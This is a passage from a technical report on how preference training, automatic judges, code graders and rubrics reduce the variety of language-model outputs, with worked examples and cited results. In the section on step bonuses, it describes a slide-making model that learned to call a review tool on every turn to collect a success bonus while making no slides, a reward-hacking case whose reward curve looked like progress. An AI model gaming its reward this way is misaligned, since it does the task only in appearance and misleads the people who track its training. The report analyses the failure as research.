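On the task of picking 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often, and they got the format right as often as runs with ordinary training. In a second test, closer to ordinary use, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real user conversations with a reward model as judge, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar online algorithm.

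| Model | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA's answers scored higher on a reward model not used in training, and MARA came first on a measure of varied wording. The evidence that it produces more varied content is weaker. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version stands out. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, was no better than under GRPO and lower than before training.

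Tests on models that design drug molecules showed a similar pattern. In one test, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the existing method, but MARA's molecules were no more varied in structure.

MARA's most useful property for judge-labelled data may be that it ignores differences in reward above the threshold. If a list and equally good prose both pass, the list's 1.14-point advantage disappears. But the judge's scores still determine what passes, so a bad answer that the judge scores too highly would be boosted along with the good ones. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual answers, not kinds of answer, so lists would still dominate if many more of them passed. Long answers could gain too, because a longer text usually has a lower total probability under the reference policy and so gets a larger bonus.

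### Preference collapse and preference matching

MARA treats all good answers as equally desirable. One could instead train the policy to give each answer as often as people prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual objective generally does not achieve this, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

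Suppose that 70% of people prefer being suggested coffee to being suggested tea. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always suggests coffee, and it would do the same if the split were 51 to 49. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the optimal policy suggests coffee 70% of the time, but only if the reference policy suggests the two drinks equally often. If the reference policy suggests coffee 90% of the time, the optimal policy does so 95% of the time. If the reference policy suggests coffee 10% of the time, the figure is 21%, so the optimal policy mostly suggests tea, the minority's choice. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the figure to over 99.9% when the reference policy suggests both drinks equally often. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy practically disregards the minority, preference collapse.

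They looked for the conditions that produce it in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by sampling two answers to each prompt. The reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the cause, since a text's probability generally shrinks with every added word. But the comparison is between exact texts, and a model can give any particular long answer a tiny probability and still write long answers often. The result may therefore overstate how strongly the model favours one kind of answer.

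To remove the dependence on the reference policy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty and maximise

E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)].

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The same derivation as before, with β = 1 and no reference policy, gives an optimum proportional to exp(r(x, y)). The policy then suggests coffee 70% of the time from any starting point, and writes lists 75.75% of the time in the earlier example. Xiao and colleagues prove that entropy is the only regulariser of its kind that always makes the policy match the reward model's preferences, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum.

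Without the reference policy, nothing keeps the text readable. Suppose one sensible answer has a reward of 5 and a million nonsensical ones have a reward of −5 each. The optimal policy would give each nonsensical answer a very low probability, but together they would make up 98% of its output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is and is normally low for fluent writing. In the OPT-1.3B experiment, it was 2,344 with the new regulariser and about 7 with ordinary training.

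Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only for answers that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keep a KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B, at β = 1, this reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. But the outputs became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their likelihood threshold may concentrate the policy on answers that were already likely under the reference model.

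Preference matching would also reproduce a judge's biases. If the judge chooses markdown over equally good prose 97% of the time, a policy that matches it will use markdown 97% of the time. Xiao and colleagues intend the method only for questions that depend on opinion. On a factual question, a reward that favours the right answer by 70 to 30 would lead the policy to give the wrong answer 30% of the time.

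### DPO when the labels never vary

So far the reward gap has been finite. With DPO it need not be. For a pair in which a beats b, DPO minimises −log σ(m), where

m = β[log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))].

The loss falls from 0.69 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5 but never reaches zero, so increasing m always lowers it further.

Disagreement among the labels would stop this growth. If a share p of the labels for the pair favour a, the average loss is

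−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

which is lowest when σ(m) = p. At p = 75.75% the best m is 1.14, and at 99% it is 4.6. At 100% the second term disappears and no finite m is best.

The KL coefficient can't prevent this. In DPO, β only determines how m translates into probabilities, because the odds between a and b grow by a factor of exp(m/β). A larger β makes the odds grow less for each increase in m, but if m has no limit, neither do the odds, whether β is 0.1 or 10.

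Judge-labelled data typically has a single verdict for each pair, so a judge that scores a list 8 and the equivalent prose 7.9 produces the same label as one that scores them 8 and 2.

In practice, several things slow the growth. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. The policy also learns from many prompts at once, so any pairs that prose wins hold back a general preference for lists, but the labels provide no such restraint if lists win every time.

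A developer can also treat each label as only 99% certain, which caps m at 4.6. At β = 0.1, this cap still allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 10^20. At β = 0.5, the value that LLM-jp used, the factor is about 9,800.

A growing gap doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more common. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer declines faster. The lost probability goes to answers that the judge never compared.

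### A guaranteed probability can still be negligible

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that the KL penalty guards against mode collapse. They train one model, the generator, to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them, and they want the errors to stay varied. They prove that if the reference policy gives every option some probability, so does the optimal policy, and conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

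The proof is correct for a finite reward and a positive β, since an exponential is never zero. But it sets no minimum probability. Juneja and colleagues note that the policy concentrates on the highest-value options as the penalty's coefficient approaches zero. In the list example at β = 0.1, prose has a probability of about one in 88,000. A user who asked the same question 100 times would have roughly a 0.1% chance of seeing any prose, and would need about 61,000 attempts for an even chance. Online training would rarely sample prose either, so the judge would almost never be able to reward it.

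Juneja and colleagues also add an entropy bonus, which helps somewhat. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy when training uses both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. With both coefficients at 0.1, the optimal policy in the list example writes lists 99.7% of the time. The odds between the algebraic and geometric solutions fall from 19:1 to about 4:1. An entropy bonus can therefore make a rare good answer more common relative to an equally good one, which a KL penalty alone cannot do, but it also makes bad answers more likely.

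Other researchers have questioned whether the KL penalty protects variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes a pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing the reward by an outcome's probability instead. *SAGE* keeps the penalty but changes the reference it pulls towards, because the usual reference can concentrate learning on reasoning methods that already dominate.

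The simplest option is to raise β, which works if quality affects the judge's score much more than format does. Suppose a poor answer scores 3 points below a good list, good prose scores 1.14 points below it, and all three are equally likely before training. At β = 0.5, the good list becomes about 400 times as likely as the poor answer but only 10 times as likely as the good prose. But a judge that chooses markdown 97% of the time has a format gap of about 3.5 points, which puts good prose below the poor answer. Good prose is then less likely than the poor answer at every value of β.

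## Whether automatic judges narrow outputs more than human labels do

A policy can lose variety even when it is trained on human labels, because the reward learned from those labels also scores one kind of answer highest, and training can concentrate on it. The evidence on how much more variety a policy loses when an automatic judge replaces human labellers is mostly indirect, because most comparisons change the answers as well as the labeller. Different measures of variety can also disagree.

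### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measures of diversity count words. One of them, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of answers, divided by the total number of n-grams. If a model answers the request "Write a metaphor about time" with "Time is a river" and "Hours flow past like water", all nine words are different and distinct-1 is 100%. If it answers with "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief", only five of the eight words are different and distinct-1 is 62.5%. The second pair scores lower even though it contains two ideas and the first pair repeats the same one.

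Self-BLEU also measures wording. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, scores how much of a text's wording also appears in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer using the other answers as references, then averages the scores, so a higher value means more repetition across answers.

Researchers compare meanings by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The embedding spread is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which is close to 0 when the answers all mean the same and close to 1 when they are unrelated. The Vendi score uses the similarities between embeddings to calculate an effective number of different answers, so 16 identical answers count as 1 and 16 unrelated answers count as 16.

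An LLM judge can also assess the variety of ideas in a set of outputs. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) gives a judge two sets of solutions and asks which contains more distinct approaches, with instructions to ignore wording, formatting and verbosity. This measure is closer to what a reader means by variety, but it depends on the judge following those instructions.

Applied to repeated answers to one prompt, these measures can reveal mode collapse. Applied to answers to different prompts, they can reveal homogenisation.

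The choice of diversity measure can reverse a result. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models before and after post-training (all the training stages after basic text prediction). In stories by the reasoning version, variety of wording, measured by a length-corrected variant of distinct-n, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but variety of meaning, measured by embedding spread, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

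### Why scores for single answers miss collapse

A judge that never sees two of a model's answers together can't detect whether the model repeats itself. Suppose one model writes ten different jokes about coffee, another writes the same joke ten times, and the judge gives every joke 8 out of 10. Both models average 8, and more scoring won't separate them.

Collapse can even raise the average score. If the ten different jokes score from 7.1 to 8.0 in steps of 0.1, they average 7.55, while a model that tells only the best one averages 8. Collapse can raise win rates in the same way.

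In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, an LLM judge preferred the post-trained Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a similar case from Pandey's study of production systems, where accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

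### People's taste for familiar text

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023, as summarised by Karouzos and colleagues, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduced the variety of answers both to a single prompt and across prompts.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this loss to the labels. They argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward that people's labels imply as

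r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a base model and stands for how typical it is, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. A positive α means that people give typical answers extra credit.

With this reward, the optimal policy under the KL penalty is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

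Training would leave the relative odds of two equally useful answers unchanged without the bias, but the bias raises those odds to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, so an answer that was 19 times as likely as an equally useful one becomes 361 times as likely.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

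These values can't go straight into the formula because the fit used the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, which is much larger in magnitude for long texts. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being the more helpful one. A 42% increase corresponds to a reward lead of 0.35. With that lead, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the more typical answer by about 33 at β = 0.1 and by about 2 at β = 0.5.

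However, when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, and the raters may have been rewarding that. The HelpSteer result shows that human labels favour typical text, but some of that preference may reflect quality rather than bias.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. This should work because a collapsed model returns its most typical response to any prompt, and the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. The table gives the average embedding spread across several models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

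| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five per request, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list, without any probabilities, produced between 59% and 89% of the improvement. Human raters saw the same pattern in the jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse.

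Either way, much of the variety is still in the model after post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme case of the same contrast. On prompts where every option should have been equally likely, more than 94% of separate calls returned the same option, although the models could describe the right distribution. A test that samples one answer at a time therefore measures what most users will see, but it overstates how much variety the model has lost.

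### Losses that begin before preference training

Models don't always lose most of their output variety during preference training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks after each stage of Olmo 3's training. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding spread remained.

| Version | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
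| Reasoning | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Chat | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while imitating example answers, nearly all of which came from two other models. The chat version started from that narrowed model and then imitated answers from a broader set of sources. This restored some of the variety, but DPO then removed it again.

Other models lose variety at different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage that reduces variety most differs between model families.

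Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, directly tested the effect of the source of training answers, without using preference labels. They took about 15,000 questions with human-written answers and had language models answer the same questions. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on one of three sets: the human answers, answers from a single Llama model, or answers from four different models.

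Breadth was measured by the original model's perplexity on the fine-tuned model's outputs, with higher perplexity indicating greater breadth. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity was 1.30 on the original model's own outputs, 1.26 after training on a single source, 1.38 with four sources, and 2.68 with human answers. Using several sources avoided the narrowing seen with one, but human answers increased breadth far more.

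Fine-tuning also reduced the models' tendency to favour their own text when they acted as judges. The reduction was largest with human data, smaller with data from several sources, and smallest with data from one source.

However, the single source was always a Llama model, so that condition combined a lack of variety with training on text from the model's own family. Using four equal-sized samples from one unrelated model would have separated these two factors. The human answers were also about a third as long as the machine-written ones, which may explain part of their effect.

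Datasets labelled by automatic judges usually contain machine-written answers. If a policy trained on such a dataset produces less varied outputs than one trained on human-written answers with human labels, the cause may be the source of the answers rather than the judge.

### Whether judges favour familiar text more than people do

An automatic judge could narrow outputs more than human labels do if it favoured typical text more strongly than people do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with people on the same pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They grouped the pairs by the difference in the judge's perplexity on the two answers and counted how often people and the judge chose each one. Four of the six open models tested favoured the less surprising (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. In a later test, every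 Llama 2 and Llama 3 model tested did.

People and judges rated the same pairs, so differences in quality can't explain the gap. But the first six judges were weak models from 2023, and a judge that can't follow an argument may rate it on fluency instead. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports a similar preference in a stronger judge, GPT-4, whose top-rated summaries were more predictable than those that experts rated highest.

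Wataoka and colleagues also proposed that judges favour their own text because it is familiar to them. Later evidence is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own answers to coding problems when the comparison included only highly predictable answers. Chae and colleagues point out that a judge's own selections should also be familiar to it, yet their judges didn't favour those selections once the source was hidden. These findings weaken the familiarity explanation of self-preference, but a judge can still favour predictable text regardless of who wrote it.

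*Verbalized Sampling* compares how often five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in different preference datasets. They did so in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, 56.2% to 60.8% of pairs from HelpSteer2, which humans rated, and 51.6% to 56.4% of pairs from a dataset of human-labelled summaries. GPT-4's labels therefore favoured typical text about as much as one set of human labels and more than the other. The datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the figures don't isolate the labeller's effect, and a good answer may be more probable because it is good.

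If a judge preferred typical text twice as strongly as people do, the effect on an optimal policy would more than double. In the HelpSteer example, the reward lead would rise from 0.35 to 0.70, and at β = 0.1 the odds would grow by a factor of about 1,100 instead of 33.

### Similar answers from different models

Judges might also make different developers' models more alike, since many developers use the same few judges. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of current models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

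Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers were variations on a river, and a smaller group were about a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

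The random pairs are a poor baseline because they answer different requests, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Twenty-five people describing the same phone case would also write similar sentences, and without human answers to compare, it is hard to know how much of the 0.8 is excessive. Jiang and colleagues also do not identify a cause. They mention shared data and contamination from machine-written text as possibilities, but do not determine whether the similarity comes from initial training or later stages.

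In their second experiment, they collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs, then compared the human averages with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. Agreement was noticeably lower for answers that people rated about equally and for answers on which people disagreed.

Some of that drop would occur with any judge. A judge that is typically half a point off will get the order mostly right when average human ratings run from 1 to 5, but not when they run only from 3.8 to 4.2. Those averages are also less precise where people disagree. The finding still matters for training, because answers of similar quality are where variety could survive. When a reward model scores one of them higher for no reason that people share, the policy learns to stop producing the others.

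Human labels can preserve some of the disagreement among people. Suppose 60% of people prefer joke A to joke B, an automatic judge picks A 90% of the time, and the reference policy tells the two jokes equally often. The table shows how often the optimal policy would tell A.

| β | Trained on people's labels | Trained on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.99% |

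At β = 1, most of the narrowing comes from the judge. At β = 0.1, human labels alone reduce joke B to 2%, so the judge can remove only that remainder. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives a similar result for two outcomes, in which RLHF greatly over-represents the majority. Replacing the judge with people would therefore add little variety to a policy trained with a small β.

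### Changing only the labeller

The cleanest test would be to train two policies on the same prompts and answers with the same algorithm, one using human labels and the other using a judge's labels, and compare how varied their outputs are. None of the studies above does this.

Some sources come close to making this comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a version of RLAIF that replaces the human labels in RLHF with machine labels and keeps the rest of the process. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented facts when the policy trained on machine labels did not, while the latter sometimes wrote less coherent summaries. These observations are about the quality of the outputs and don't address how varied they were.

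The two Olmo 3 versions offer a rougher comparison. The reasoning version's DPO pairs were made without a judge, by preferring a larger model's answer to a smaller one's, and DPO removed about 11% of the remaining variety. The chat version's pairs included many that GPT-4.1 had judged, and DPO removed about 37%. But the chat version also answered without reasoning first, was trained on some multi-turn conversations, and had more variety before DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to this greater initial variety.

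Part of the data needed for a proper test already exists. MultiPref has labels from four people for each pair, and Findeis and colleagues compared them with GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the same pairs. A researcher could train one set of policies on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, one on a randomly chosen person's label for each pair, and one on the four people's majority label. Each set would need several random seeds and several values of β, since the effect of the labeller may depend on β.

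A fourth set would help to explain any difference. A judge is more consistent than a crowd, and consistent labels push a policy further from its starting point. To make the fourth set, the researcher could flip some of the judge's labels at random until they were only as consistent as people's. If a policy trained on this set kept as much variety as one trained on human labels, the judge's consistency would be the cause. If it were still narrower, the cause would be the judge's particular preferences.

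The researcher should also compare variety between policies that fresh human raters judge equal in quality, because a policy that has learned little will look varied. The researcher would also have to make sure that the human labels come from people. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warned that paid workers increasingly hand labeling tasks to chatbots. They also noted that people's mistakes can be correlated, but those mistakes are probably more independent than repeated verdicts from one judge.

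Even this experiment would cover only offline training on existing answers. In online training, each labeller would influence which answers the policy writes next, so a small difference between labellers' preferences could grow.

### When narrowing is wanted

Losing variety does no harm when the lost answers were wrong. For example, a model that gives five different answers to a sum becomes less varied if it learns to give only the right one. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of Olmo's narrowing came from losing wrong answers by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the narrowing remained, so most of it came from removing mistakes. On another coding test, 38% remained, and on mathematics problems, 57% to 64% did. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as length limits, 83% remained.

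A model with less varied outputs is often better for a user who asks only once. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56% of the time and the reasoning version 93%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, which still left it below the reasoning version's accuracy with one answer. The same method raised the reasoning version's accuracy by only 0.4 points because its answers were nearly all the same.

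Agreement between samples is harmful when the model is confidently wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's accuracy. Losing diversity is also harder to justify on questions where people reasonably disagree. On PRISM, which includes questions about contested values, the reasoning version lost 78% of the base model's embedding spread. That figure doesn't show whether any opinions disappeared, since a model can express the same range of views in more uniform language.

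Consistency can be a goal. A bank may want its assistant to use the same calm tone with every customer, and a judge that enforces this tone is working as intended. But the assistant would still serve customers poorly if it gave them all the same savings advice.

Whether a policy has collapsed depends on how varied its answers should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines mode collapse as outputs that are more alike than those of a chosen target, and finds that some models' outputs are instead more varied than the target's. If the target is people's answers and 70% of people would suggest coffee, a policy that suggests coffee 70% of the time has not collapsed, and one that suggests coffee and tea equally often is too varied.

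## Graders written as code: tests, answer checkers and rubrics

Grading with code can keep an LLM judge's biases, such as a preference for bold text, out of the training data, because a program applies only the criteria its author wrote into it. But code can grade only what it can measure, and it usually gives all passing answers the same reward, however similar they are. Rubrics extend this approach to open-ended questions by splitting quality into separate checks, but a language model usually has to carry them out.

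### How a check becomes a reward or a pair

A unit test runs the code in an answer on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. An exact-answer check extracts the final answer to a problem and compares it with the answer key. Training on such pass-or-fail rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For DPO, any passing answer counts as preferred to any failing one.

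A pass/fail grader can't rank two passing answers, so a preference pair needs one pass and one failure. If each sample has an independent 50% chance of passing, four samples will include both on 87.5% of prompts. At a 95% pass rate, this falls to 18.5%. As the policy improves, fewer prompts therefore produce pairs, and those pairs do nothing to help it keep several kinds of correct answer.

A format check can give partial credit. In *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026), which trained a model to make slides, one part of the reward scored each slide on four things, worth up to 0.25 each: a title, the right number of sections, a word count close to the target, and text in every section. A slide with a title, the wrong number of sections (worth 0.10), half the target number of words and no empty sections would score 0.725. Bold text doesn't affect this score, but the word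 target still favors a particular length, and nonsense with the right structure and length would get full marks. Other parts of the reward assessed content and design.

### Judging programs written by a language model

A language model can also write the grading code. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) introduced one such system, PAJAMA (Program-As-a-Judge for Automated Model Assessment). GPT-4o wrote 52 Python programs that score an answer on properties such as readability or word overlap with the question. Each program votes for the answer it scores higher. A statistical model estimates each program's accuracy from how often the programs agree, weights their votes accordingly, and produces preference labels for training a reward model.

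Writing the programs cost about five cents, while having GPT-4o label one dataset of 60,000 pairs would cost an estimated $184. A reward model trained on PAJAMA's labels for the JudgeLM dataset scored 67% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, compared with 95% for one trained on an LLM judge's labels. On the harder chat questions, the model trained on PAJAMA's labels did better, scoring 57% against 49%.

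GPT-4o also wrote the criteria. The structure criterion gives higher scores to answers with more headings, emphasised text and words like "therefore", so a language model's bias toward formatting can end up in the code.

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) tested a later version, in which programs can abstain and uncertain pairs can be sent to an LLM judge. The programs alone matched the reference labels on 78% of pairs across five datasets, compared with 86% for GPT-5. Reversing the order of the answers never changed a verdict, but adding rich formatting to one of two equally good answers changed 23% of verdicts, more than for any of the nine small open models tested as judges.

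A coding agent then deleted the programs' bonuses for numbered lists, bullets and colon headings, which reduced the share of changed verdicts to 14%. The formatted answer's win rate went from 49% to 53%, still close to the 50% expected with no preference for or against formatting. The remaining effect may come from programs that measure other features altered by formatting, such as sentence length. A developer can at least find and remove a bonus in code, which isn't possible with an LLM judge.

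### One solution where many would pass

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy gives them in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, but actual training can narrow the mix further. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues measured this narrowing in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), using problems with several correct solutions. The tasks are colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing a Python function, solving an equation, and choosing ingredients for a snack. The checking program reports whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. Two Python functions count as the same solution if they return the same numbers for the inputs in the prompt, so rewording the code doesn't count as a new solution.

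The number of distinct correct solutions in a batch of samples can be a misleading measure of diversity, because it also rises with accuracy. Suppose a problem has six solutions. An inaccurate policy is right 10% of the time and uses all six equally. An accurate policy is always right but gives one solution 90% of the time and each of the others 2%. Eight samples would contain on average about 0.8 distinct solutions from the inaccurate policy and 1.7 from the accurate one, although the accurate policy's solutions are far more concentrated on a single answer.

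d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore use

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. PCMD (pairwise correct-mode diversity) is the probability that two correct answers use different solutions. In the example, it is 0.83 for the inaccurate policy and 0.19 for the accurate one.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with three RLVR algorithms on each of the five tasks, and PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training, that number was as low as 22, depending on the algorithm.

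Much stronger models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 1,024 of its attempts at a harder set of graph-colouring problems, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time. On Python problems with several hundred solutions on average, 512 attempts found between one and four different solutions. These results don't show that RLVR caused the repetition, because there was no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

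The proposed remedy, replay, keeps solutions in training after the policy stops sampling them. It stores one correct example of each solution the policy finds, up to 16 per prompt, and keeps training on all of them equally. d'Aliberti and colleagues call it Re:Max when added to the MaxRL algorithm and Re:Dr when added to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows PCMD for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B after training with Dr. GRPO.

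| Task | Average number of known solutions | PCMD without replay | PCMD with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 6.3 | 0.003 | 0.711 |
| Arithmetic | 4.5 | 0.017 | 0.538 |
| Python | 229 | 0.000 | 0.111 |
| Equations | 5.0 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| Snacks | 18.2 | 0.000 | 0.484 |

Replay restored much of the possible variety in graph colouring but almost none in equations. It also raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 34 percentage points on average, so the added variety did not reduce accuracy. The gains were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose average PCMD rose by 0.13 with Dr. GRPO and 0.09 with MaxRL. Weighting the stored solutions by how often the policy found them preserved less variety than weighting them equally.

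Replay can keep only solutions that the policy has already found. On the Python and snack tasks, a KL penalty worked better because the starting model already gave varied answers. Replay also needs a rule for deciding whether two answers are the same solution, which would be much harder to write for essays than for graph colourings.

### A bonus for any successful step

A program can also reward the wrong event. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's slide-making model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had 14 tools for tasks such as searching the web, creating slides and reviewing the deck. Its reward for each step was the change in the deck's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Successfully finishing the deck earned 0.1.

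The review tool reports success whatever state the deck is in. After 200 training steps, the model completed 46 of 48 test decks, with an average quality of 0.72 out of 1. After 300 steps, it took two useful actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. After 1,000 steps, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides, earning 0.01 per call, 0.35 in total.

By the same formula, a deck as good as those at step 200 would have earned about 0.72 from quality alone. Another strategy could therefore have earned more than the review loop, but the loop was the safest because the more useful tools could fail. Training also had no KL penalty, and the algorithm compared only two samples at a time and rescaled any difference between their rewards to +1 and −1, so a lead of 0.01 counted as much as a lead of 0.7.

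Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam note that rewarding changes in quality is a standard technique that leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee doesn't cover the extra 0.01. The average training reward rose from −0.95 to about −0.1 as the model collapsed, so the reward curve alone would have looked like progress. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest penalising both repetition and the use of tools that only report status, comparing more samples, and adding a KL penalty, but did not test these changes.

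### How a rubric combines its criteria

A rubric reward is typically a weighted average,

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that an exact-answer check is a rubric with one criterion. They had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

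The weighted average lets minor points make up for a major omission. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has one essential criterion (saying when to seek urgent care) and four optional tips. An answer with all four tips but no urgent-care advice scores 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. An answer with only the urgent-care advice scores 1/2.2, or 0.45. If these two answers formed a preference pair, the first would be labeled as preferred.

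Code can check some rubric criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check against a known target from those that need an LLM judge. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with answer checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

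### Whether rubric gains transfer

Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics can help on tasks without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, a model trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on an LLM judge's direct scores. Using the same criteria for every prompt worked less well.

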